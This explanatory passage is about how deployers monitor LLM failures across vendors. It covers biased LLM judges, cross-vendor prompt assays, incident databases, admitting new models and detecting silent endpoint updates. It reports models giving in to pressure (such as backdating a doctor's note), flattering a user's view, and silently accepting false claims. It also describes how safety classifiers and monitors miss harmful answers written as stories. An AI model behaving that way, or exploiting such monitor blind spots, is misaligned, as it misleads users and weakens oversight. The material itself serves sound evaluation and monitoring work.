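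These were openly available models, and some of the larger judges were less biased. But a moderate bias can still distort a comparison between vendors. Suppose 2% of summaries from each of two vendors are wrong, and a judge from the first vendor misses half of the first vendor's errors but only a quarter of the second's. The insurer would see failure rates of 1% and 1.5%, even though the models are equally good. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error rates against known answers for each combination of model and judge, so even a pooled monitor needs some model-specific work.

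Adding a second judge from another vendor may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 on one standard test, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini judges. A leading judge and an open-weight one (whose weights anyone can download) tended to share fewer errors than two judges from the same group. A mixed pair would therefore give the insurer more independent evidence, though not necessarily the most accurate verdict.

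A model's confidence isn't a reliable guide to shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though it used only 46 questions and not every comparison between the models was statistically significant. To find errors that the models and the judge all share, the deployer needs people or records that can supply the right answer.

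### The same prompts for many vendors

Multiple-choice tests show little about how models treat people. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) sent identical prompts to models from many vendors and compared the replies. Some behaviours appeared in nearly all the models, while others depended on the vendor or the model's generation.

When asked to pick any word, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries, and it made up 41% of all answers. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 94% of the time. These prompts have no right answer, so question difficulty can't explain the agreement. The most common word varied by language. It was "cat" in Japanese and Polish, and "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic. Pooling answers across languages would therefore make the models look less uniform than they are within each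 language.

Parikh also tested whether a user's phrasing changed how models chose between two reasonable options, such as renting or buying. Adding "right?" to a suggestion made one model 32 percentage points more likely to endorse it and another 32 points less likely. The effect also reversed between older and newer models in the same family, going from +4 to −28 for GPT, from +7 to −32 for Claude and from +16 to −11 for Qwen. Parikh's figures imply an average of about −5 across all models, so a pooled result would suggest slight resistance to pressure and hide large effects in both directions.

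The word "maybe?" had a more consistent effect than "right?", raising agreement in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. A deployer could reasonably pool results across models to track the effect of "maybe?", but would need a separate result for each model to track that of "right?".

Another set of prompts put models under social pressure. In one, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous, and in another, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, and those from mid-2025 onwards 23%. Parikh used 17 codes to record how the models held firm or gave in, and six of these varied with the laboratory, not the release date. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered alternatives more often than the rest. Google's cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average, Meta's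 questioned the user's plan more often, and OpenAI's gave fewer warnings.

Most of the codes behind these results matched a human reader's labels well, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80 to 0.87. Self-citation scored only 0.54. This is presumably the code on which Google's models stand out, so that finding is less certain. If the finding holds, a monitor that recognises refusals by their references to the model's own rules would probably catch more of Google's refusals than of OpenAI's.

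The harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, may matter too. Parikh gave coding agents a false claim that the documentation in their files contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with the claim in three of six replies in Google's own harness and in all six in OpenCode. With so few replies, a gap this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if the harness made no difference. The result is weak evidence about the harness's effect, but it is a reason to log which harness was used.

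The study has other limits. Parikh measured each behaviour with one wording, although his own results show that changing one word can matter a lot. The agent tests used three runs per scenario, and the other tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off. The trends across generations are observational, since newer models also differ in size and training. Vendors may also have changed the older models since releasing them.

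### Incident records pooled across vendors

Public incident databases pool failures on a larger scale than any deployer can. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports about harm from AI, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. But it has no denominator. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, the number of reports depends on three things:

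reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

If vendor A has 40 reported incidents and vendor B has 10, but people use A's model 20 times as much, A has only a fifth as many reports per use as B. Even the per-use comparison assumes that the press is equally likely to report on both vendors.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the database against better records. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first using the database and then using the state's reports. The two results matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.062, or almost no agreement beyond chance. The monthly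 counts had a correlation of only 0.123.

Self-driving cars are a hard test because the database had only 75 incidents over more than ten years, and none in most months. A subject with more reports might do better. The result still supports the conclusion of Abraham and colleagues that "incident counts alone cannot measure risk". From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents was flat, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. That fall was not statistically significant, but testing for it required mileage data.

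Abraham and colleagues' analysis of deepfakes shows that the timing of reported incidents can also mislead. Reports surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, they dated the change to March 2022. They estimated availability from the number of users who had starred the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a rough guide to how many people used it.

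A deployer's own complaints file has the same problem. Complaints about letters may double because the insurer has sent twice as many, or because staff have learned where to complain. A labelled random sample of outputs avoids this, since the insurer knows how many it checked. Complaints and public incidents are more useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to count.

Pooled records can also reveal connections between vendors. CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported on test incidents at Meta and Google that involved the same contractor. Comparing the models' answers would not have revealed this connection, because it lay outside the models. Records sorted only by vendor would also keep the incidents apart, but a pooled record with a field for contractors would link them. An insurer could add similar fields for its search tool, prompt template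 and LLM judge.

### Which failures to pool

The case for pooling is strongest for failures that begin in the inputs or in a shared component, such as missing information in long documents, errors on unusual medical cases and faults in a common document collection. Different models often fail on the same difficult material. Failures too rare to count can also go into a common record if each entry includes the model, the harness and the suppliers involved.

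Deployers need separate results for each model on behaviour under pressure, refusals and responses to a user's suggestions, because these differ widely between vendors and generations, and effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. They also need separate results for any failure that may follow a vendor's update. If they use an LLM judge, they need its error rate for each model it scores, even if they later combine the corrected results.

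For most deployers this is still an inference from tests, because none of these studies tracked whether the failure rates of several models in live use rose and fell together. A deployer can check this in its own log. Suppose three models handle steady traffic, and each one's weekly failure count has a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation of their combined count will be about 26 if the three vary independently, and 45 if they rise and fall in perfect step. A result near 26 means that most changes are specific to one model, so the separate charts deserve more attention. A result near 45 points to a common cause, which the pooled chart can detect better.

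## What happens when a new model joins a pooled monitor

When the insurer adds a fourth model, its pooled monitor can label the new model's first answer within seconds. The existing categories, the rules based only on the text and any fixed limits on failure rates apply immediately.

The insurer still has no baseline for the new model, no proof that its output monitor is as accurate on the new model's answers as on the other models', and no categories for failures that its older models never produced.

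The pooled chart can't fill these gaps, because a model with little traffic barely changes the pooled rate. If a new model writes 5% of a deployer's 30,000 weekly answers and the other models fail on 1% of theirs, the new model would have to fail on about 4.5% of its answers before the expected pooled rate reached the chart's upper limit of 1.17%.

### A baseline from the first few hundred answers

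A new model that produces no failures at first may still have a meaningful failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. No failures in 300 outputs therefore gives an upper 95% bound of about 1%. A model that fails on 1% of its outputs would have about a one in twenty chance of producing 300 without a failure.

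The bound shrinks slowly. The insurer needs 3,000 clean outputs to lower it to 0.1% and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. Failures that cluster within conversations weaken the evidence further. If conversations have ten outputs each, with a correlation of 0.1, 300 outputs carry about as much information as 160 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 1.9%.

Once failures appear, the deployer can estimate a failure rate, but not very precisely. Six failures in 300 outputs give a raw rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the new model could be better than the existing ones or four times as bad.

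### Borrowing from the existing models

The deployer can get a steadier estimate of the new model's failure rate by combining its results with data from the deployer's other models, a method called *partial pooling*. The other models' failure rates supply a *prior*, a distribution of the rates that seem plausible before the new model produces any output. The beta distribution is a convenient choice. Beta(2, 198) works as if the deployer had already seen 2 failures and 198 good outputs. Its mean is 1%, and it puts the failure rates of 95% of models between about 0.1% and 2.8%.

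Updating the prior only requires adding the new model's 6 failures and 294 good outputs to its parameters, which turns Beta(2, 198) into Beta(8, 492). The updated mean is 8/500, or 1.6%. This is lower than the new model's raw rate of 2% because it is a weighted average, with 40% of the weight on the existing models' 1% and 60% on the new model's 2%. The 95% interval narrows to between 0.7% and 2.9%. The prior's weight shrinks as outputs accumulate, falling to 6% after 3,000 outputs.

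The calculation assumes that the new model resembles the models behind the prior, which may not hold if it comes from a new vendor. Suppose its true failure rate is 5%, and 15 of its first 300 outputs are bad. Partial pooling gives 17/500, or 3.4%, so the deployer would underestimate the failure rate by about a third.

The deployer can count a new model's failures to check whether the prior fits it. If the prior is right, the model will produce six or more failures in 300 outputs about one time in six, so six is no surprise. It will produce 15 or more less than one time in 200, so after such a result the deployer should drop the prior and use the raw rate. For behaviour that varies by laboratory, such as the responses to social pressure that Parikh measured, it would be safer not to base the prior on other vendors' models.

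A deployer with three models can hardly know how much models differ in general, so the width of the prior is also uncertain. The deployer can try a weaker prior with the same mean, such as Beta(0.5, 49.5), which gives an estimate of 1.9% for the six failures. If 1.6% and 1.9% would lead to different decisions, the deployer needs more outputs.

### How a judge can make the newcomer look safer

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. In practice, most of them come from an output monitor whose error rates may differ between models.

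Suppose that an old model and a new one both fail on 2% of their outputs. An LLM judge wrongly flags 1% of good outputs from either model (a specificity of 99%), but it catches 90% of the old model's failures and only 60% of the new one's. In 10,000 outputs from each model, the judge flags 278 from the old one (180 failures and 98 good outputs) and 218 from the new one (120 failures and 98 good outputs). The new model looks safer because its flag rate is 2.18%, compared with 2.78% for the old one. If the new model failed on 3% of its outputs, its flag rate would be about the same as the old model's.

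Differences of this size do occur. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, which may explain part of this gap, since Qwen2.5-72B was checking another Qwen model. But nearly all the checkers missed more of the stronger models' errors, in general knowledge and verbal reasoning as well as in mathematics.

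Zhou and colleagues traced the pattern to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can spot without solving the problem. Strong models make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. If both models were wrong on 10% of answers, a judge with the detection rates above and no false flags would report error rates of 6.8% for the weak model and 1.7% for the strong one. An upgrade could therefore appear to cut errors by three-quarters even if the true error rate stayed the same.

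### Text monitors on models they have not seen

A new model could change a monitor's error rates just by writing in a different style, without being any safer or more dangerous. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the same 100 answers in different styles, and checked with human readers that the harmful ones were still harmful. When the answers read like stories, one safety classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. Another classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed no more than before but wrongly flagged more safe answers. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four classifiers. The set had only 50 harmful answers, so the sizes of these changes are rough.

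*Guard models*, the classifiers that vendors train to recognise harmful text, also score differently depending on which model wrote the answers. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared nine of them on answers that ten models gave to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. It used F1, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct. Llama Guard 3 scored 91.2 on answers from Starling and 60.0 on answers from Llama 2. F1 also falls when harmful answers are rare, so part of the gap may come from differences in how many answers were harmful. Guard models trained on answers from several models tended to vary less. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that extra training can make guard models' verdicts steadier, even in unusual styles such as legalese and pirate talk. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026),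 which used more than 6,000 human labels, also found that judges validated on one model lose accuracy on others when someone is attacking the models.

A more recent test gives a better result. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to monitor the reasoning that other models write before they answer. The user describes a behaviour in the prompt, and OwlSight predicts whether that behaviour influenced the reasoning. The researchers then tested it, with its threshold unchanged, on reasoning from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, neither of which had contributed to its training. They scored monitors by multiplying sensitivity by specificity, so a perfect monitor scores 100 and one that guesses by coin flip scores 25. The table compares OwlSight with the better of two general-purpose judges, GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-v4-flash, when the prompt described a specific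 behaviour.

| Behaviour | Kimi-K2.6: OwlSight | Kimi-K2.6: better judge | GLM-5.3-Flash: OwlSight | GLM-5.3-Flash: better judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning method | 62.9 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 48.8 |
| Use of skills | 82.1 | 17.7 | 76.0 | 22.0 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's view) | 86.1 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Following instructions | 38.1 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 35.8 |

OwlSight did better in six of the eight comparisons. But its score for following instructions, 38.8 on the main benchmark, held up on Kimi and fell to 15.4 on GLM, which is worse than a coin flip would score. A deployer that had tested the monitor only on Kimi would have concluded that it transfers to new models. The comparison also left out the two strongest general-purpose judges from the main benchmark, where Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 68.3 against OwlSight's 69.6. OwlSight also needs the model's reasoning text, which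 a vendor may withhold.

These monitors read only text, so they avoid the problem of mismatched coordinates that activation probes face, and they can run on any model from the first day. The deployer still has to measure their accuracy on that model.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the deployer knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the rate that the judge reports. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges:

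true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old model in the example, this is (0.0278 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0178/0.89, or 2%. For the newcomer, it is 0.0118/0.59, also 2%. The correction works only if the deployer uses the newcomer's own sensitivity of 60%. Using the old model's 90% gives 1.33%, which is further from the true 2% than the uncorrected figure.

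| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Rate the judge reports | 2.78% | 2.18% |
| Corrected with the old model's error rates | 2% | 1.33% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 2% | 2% |

A team can measure the judge once and reuse the result for every new model if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the correction still works when failures become more or less common. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when sensitivity and specificity differ between models, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and mathematics questions.

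In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large, acting as judge, put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. This happened because Mistral Large was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 0 is a useless judge and 1 a perfect one) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

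Checking that J is similar for both models is not enough. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The judge still rated Gemma lower by 4.6 points, and the shared correction widened this false gap to 8.9 points.

PPI++, the method that did best, needs human labels for each model. It starts with the human-labelled failure rate in a sample of the model's outputs. It then adjusts this rate by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all outputs and its flag rate on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. PPI++ estimated that Gemma was 0.9 points behind in mathematics. In biology it estimated that Gemma was 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but about three times the true gap.

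### How many labels a newcomer needs

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled answers narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 percentage points. That may be precise enough for a model that is right 70% of the time, but it is almost useless for measuring a 2% failure rate.

Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs from the new model and find 20 failures, and the judge scores another 10,000. With the judge from the example, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the new model's failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Counting the failures in the labelled outputs estimates it to within 0.9 points, and PPI++ to within 0.7. The correction is less precise than counting because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, then divides by 0.59, which magnifies the uncertainty in those estimates.

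The judge's specificity matters especially when failures are rare. If it were 98.5% rather than 99%, the newcomer's corrected failure rate would be 1.2% instead of 2%. That half-point difference means misjudging only five more of every 1,000 good outputs, so even a careful labelling exercise can miss it.

For a new model with rare failures, the human count should be the baseline, and the judge can make it somewhat more precise. The judge becomes more useful later, when the deployer wants to know whether the failure rate has changed but can no longer label 1,000 outputs for each check. At two minutes an output, 1,000 labels take 33 hours, and the deployer has to repeat that work for every new model.

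### When the judge changes

A judge is also a model that gets updated and retired, and its replacement may be more lenient, though deployers may assume that a newer judge is better or stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared the strictness of old and new versions of three open-weight judges by having them score the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge seemed slightly stricter, though the difference could be chance.

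Mistral's new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so someone reading a few of its reports would have seen nothing wrong. Of the proposals the old version had ranked in the top 30%, 59% fell out of that group. On code reviews, the same update made the scores more lenient, but they still separated good work from bad. The failure depended on the task, so a general benchmark might have missed it.

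Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, using items of known quality from the deployer's own field. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the deployer can recalibrate. If the items' ranking has changed, the deployer has to rescore old outputs with the new judge, because no formula can restore the order. If most items get the same score, the deployer should not use the new judge for that task. Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing some of their results, then tested them on only two more pairs of judges. The audit diagnosed both pairs correctly.

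Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that newer releases do not reliably judge better. Moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to a 4-billion-parameter one brought a robust gain, but further increases in size did not, and neither did moving from one MiniMax release to the next.

A judge can also change without notice, and on a chart this looks the same as a change in the models it scores. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with *anchors*, a set of human-labelled outputs that the current judge keeps rescoring. These outputs never change, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify, and the method attributed it correctly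 in 110 of 120 runs. The common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

If all the anchors come from older models, the judge can score them exactly as before and still misjudge a new model's outputs. The insurer should therefore add labelled outputs from each new model to the set. It should also avoid changing the judge and a model in the same week. If it must change both, it can have the old and new judges each score outputs from the old and new models, which shows how much of the change in scores comes from the judge and how much from the model.

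### Failures nobody has named

A pooled monitor counts only the failures on its list. If the new model makes up policy numbers, which no earlier model did, the monitor may label letters containing them as good, and the reported failure rate will be too low.

The most direct remedy is for people to read a random sample without a checklist and describe whatever seems wrong. Parikh built his codes this way. A person read a sample of transcripts and defined the codes, and LLM judges from several vendors applied them to the rest. A human reader who could not see the judges' labels then checked each code on transcripts set aside for this check.

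The limit is the number of outputs that people can read. By the rule of three, a failure that affects 1% of outputs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 outputs, but one that affects 0.1% has only a 26% chance. Readers also have to recognise the failure, and an invented policy number looks much like a real one until they check it against the insurer's records.

Clustering can help reviewers find unusual outputs. A program turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then groups similar lists without using labels. The deployer looks for groups that come mainly from the new model. Suppose the old and new models each answer the same 1,500 requests, and one group of 60 answers contains 55 from the new model, when an even split would give 30. A reviewer can read 20 of the 55 to find out what they have in common.

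When a new model joins a pooled monitor, a new cluster of outputs often reflects something harmless, such as a habit of ending with an offer of further help. Clusters mostly reflect subject and style, so a new vendor's model may form its own clusters because it writes differently. Clustering can also miss serious errors, because a letter with the wrong dose is almost identical to one with the right dose. A better way to find such errors is to compare the new model's answers with an existing model's answers to the same requests and read the cases where the facts differ, although this still misses any error that both models make.

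After naming a new failure, the deployer has to get the monitor to recognise it. Adding a definition to the judge's prompt is easy, but the judge may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with the one they already applied. This matters most for the deployer's own rules, such as a ban on advice that most people would consider harmless.

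Training a monitor to accept new definitions may help. Yan and colleagues gave OwlSight the same reasoning with two descriptions, only one of which applied, and OwlSight scored the correct description higher in at least 94% of pairs. But for sabotage, the wrong description still scored 0.83 on average, against 1.00 for the right one, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would usually flag the reasoning under either description. A new category therefore needs its own labelled examples, including acceptable outputs that resemble the failure.

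The deployer should then apply the new category to stored outputs from its older models. Otherwise the pooled rate will rise on the day the category takes effect, even if the older models had been making the same mistake unnoticed for months.

### Admitting a new model

These methods fit together into an admission procedure, although none of the researchers above has tested the whole sequence.

Before the new model handles any live requests, the insurer runs a fixed set of prompts through it and compares the answers with stored answers from its other models. The set should include ordinary cases, past failures and requests the model should refuse, each repeated several times because answers vary. Parikh's prompt sets cost a few dollars or less per model. He warns that public prompts can end up in training data, so the insurer should keep its own set private and add new prompts regularly.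 A failure can rule a model out, but a pass shows only that the model handles these prompts.

The new model then runs in parallel with the model it may replace. The insurer sends it copies of live requests and logs its answers without sending them to customers. Both models get the same inputs, so a difference in failure rates can't come from a difference in traffic. The comparison is also more sensitive than one that uses separate requests for each model. Suppose that in 3,000 copied requests the old model alone fails on 20, the new model alone on 40, and both on another 20. The failure rates are 1.3% and 2%. That gap is 2.6 standard errors, compared with 2.0 if each model had received a separate set of 3,000 requests, because the 20 shared failures cancel out.

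A parallel run of the old and new models has to start before the old model is retired. Parallel runs work less well for long conversations, because the customer is replying to the old model's answers, not the new one's. If an agent can send payments or edit records, the new model needs simulated tools so that it doesn't carry out every action a second time.

People next label a random sample from the parallel run, perhaps 1,000 of the new model's outputs, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample provides a baseline and the judge's error rates for this model. If the labelling form has a space for "anything else wrong", the sample may also reveal unlisted failures. If the sample contained 20 failures and the judge caught 12, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The insurer can add failures from the fixed prompts, but should record them separately because they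 may be easier or harder for the judge to detect.

Once the insurer has a baseline, it can set provisional limits. Combined with the Beta(2, 198) prior, 20 failures in 1,000 outputs give an estimated failure rate of 1.8%. If the new model produces 3,000 outputs a week, the usual three standard errors put the upper limit at 2.6%. Including the uncertainty in the baseline raises the limit to about 3.2%. The insurer recalculates as labelled outputs accumulate, and the limit comes down. Fixed ceilings should not loosen in the meantime. If the insurer accepts no more than 2% bad summaries, the new model has to meet that standard from the start.

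The new model should receive live traffic last, and its share should increase in steps. At an insurer that sends 30,000 answers a week, a 1% share gives the new model 300 answers in the first week. If 5% are bad, 15 customers are affected, compared with 1,500 if the model had taken all the traffic at once. By the rule of three, a week at 1% without a serious failure shows only that such failures affect less than about 1% of answers. A week at 10% without one lowers that bound to 0.1%. The insurer should therefore base each increase on the number of answers it has checked rather than the number of days that have passed.

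At each step, the insurer assigns whole conversations to the new model at random. If staff or a router chose them, the new model might get the easy ones, and its failure rate would rise later for no apparent reason. The insurer counts the new model's answers in the pooled rate from the first day, since customers receive them, but reports them on a separate line until the model has its own baseline. The insurer keeps the old model available until the last step is complete, so it can switch back if the new model exceeds its limits.

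## Detecting that the model behind an unchanged name has changed

After a silent update, a deployer doesn't know that it has a new model to put through an admission procedure. To check for such an update, the insurer can store a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, send the same prompts again later and compare the answers. The wording will differ even if the model hasn't changed, because language models usually choose each *token* (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. So the insurer has to test whether the new answers could have come from the same distribution as the stored ones. If P is the distribution of answers at the start and Q is the distribution now, the insurer assumes that P = Q and looks for evidence against it.

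With fixed prompts, a shift in customers' questions can't be mistaken for a change in the model. The method is model-specific because each endpoint needs its own reference answers, but it requires only the model's text output or, at most, the token probabilities that some vendors return.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Interest in the problem grew after *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions under separate dates, so the researchers already knew the models differed and wanted to know how much the behaviour had changed.

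Asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March but 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 gave in March but not in June. Its replies shrank from an average of 821 characters to about four, and were often just "No".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even the March version's reasoning mostly didn't test whether a number was prime. In one reply it listed every possible divisor and said that none of them worked,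 without doing any division.

Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test in a revised version of their paper, and GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always says "composite" gets 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The March figure fits less well, because a model that always said "prime" would also get 50%. The choice of numbers may account for some of the disagreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise.

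Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a change in behaviour need not mean a loss of capability. A model acquires most of its capabilities in pre-training, which is long and expensive, and vendors don't repeat it for an existing model. Its behaviour, or how it responds to a particular prompt, also depends on fine-tuning, which is cheaper and happens regularly. After further fine-tuning, a model may therefore still be able to do a task but need a different prompt.

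The coding test shows why a deployer should care about changes in both behavior and ability. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct, so the result is not evidence that GPT-4 got worse at programming. But a product that ran the answers directly would have stopped working. Its owner could fix that by removing the marks, whereas a loss of programming ability might require another model.

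GPT-4 also directly answered fewer sensitive questions, 21% in March and 5% in June. Its refusals went from a paragraph of explanation to a single sentence of apology.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Both models did about 2 percentage points better on visual puzzles in June, yet GPT-4 failed some puzzles it had solved in March. A deployer that depended on those answers would have been worse off.

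### Comparing whole distributions

A benchmark needs an answer key, and it detects only changes that affect its own questions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that works with any prompts and needs no correct answers. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the endpoint today, E is the average over such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. If the endpoint hasn't changed, answers from different periods are as similar as answers from the same period, so the MMD is about zero. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple *string kernel*, in which k counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

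For example, suppose each word is a token, the stored answers to one prompt are "Your claim was approved" and "Your claim was denied", and today's are "We have approved it" and "We have denied it". The two answers in each pair match in three of the four positions, and no stored answer matches either of today's in any position, so the estimated MMD is 3 + 3 − 0 = 6.

A *permutation test* shows whether 6 is unusually high. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "stored" and "today" are arbitrary, so the deployer can shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate the MMD. Four answers can be split into two pairs in three ways. The real split gives 6 and the other two give −3, but the real split would come out highest by chance a third of the time, so four answers are too few to show a change. With ten answers in each group, there are 92,378 possible splits, and a real value above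 95% of the shuffled ones would be evidence of a change at the usual 5% level.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt. Some of the altered models were quantised, and others had a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes a model's text traceable. The test's median *power*, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

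Fine-tuning a model on programming examples also changed its Wikipedia answers enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time, so a deployer may not need to guess which task an update will affect. Replacing one model with another was even easier to detect. The test detected these replacements 100% of the time, except between some closely related Llama models, where the rate was about 75%.

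In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so they could run the models themselves and use those answers as the reference. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit model, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as distant from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

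Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of the company and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check the results.

With a closed model, the insurer can't run the weights itself to get reference answers, so it has to use the endpoint's own earlier answers. The test can then detect a change since those answers were collected, but it can't show whether the vendor was already serving something other than the advertised model.

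### Looking at probabilities instead of words

Model Equality Testing needs hundreds of answers per check, which becomes expensive if the deployer checks every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced each request to a one-letter prompt, "x", and a one-token reply. They also had the endpoint return the model's log probabilities for the most likely tokens.

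Log probabilities contain far more information than the token the model chooses. Suppose the probability of one token falls from 61% to 54%. A deployer that counted how often the model chose that token would need several hundred replies from before the drop, and as many from after it, to be confident of the difference. But the token's log probability falls from about −0.49 to −0.62 in every reply.

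The numbers fluctuate slightly even between identical requests, because vendors process requests in batches and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average each token's log probability over several requests and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens move by 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30, S is 0.19. A permutation test then shows whether the usual fluctuations could have produced a difference that large.

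To measure sensitivity, they built *TinyChange*, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each model. Some were fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, each on a single conversation. Others had some weights removed or random noise added to their weights. Across five models, log-probability tracking reached an AUROC of 0.915 and often detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It scored at least 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was missing, whereas Model Equality Testing reached that score only when half the weights were missing. All the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model much less.

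The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many vendors, but only 164 (23%) returned them. Vendors can also restrict the method later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, although not through its own service.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

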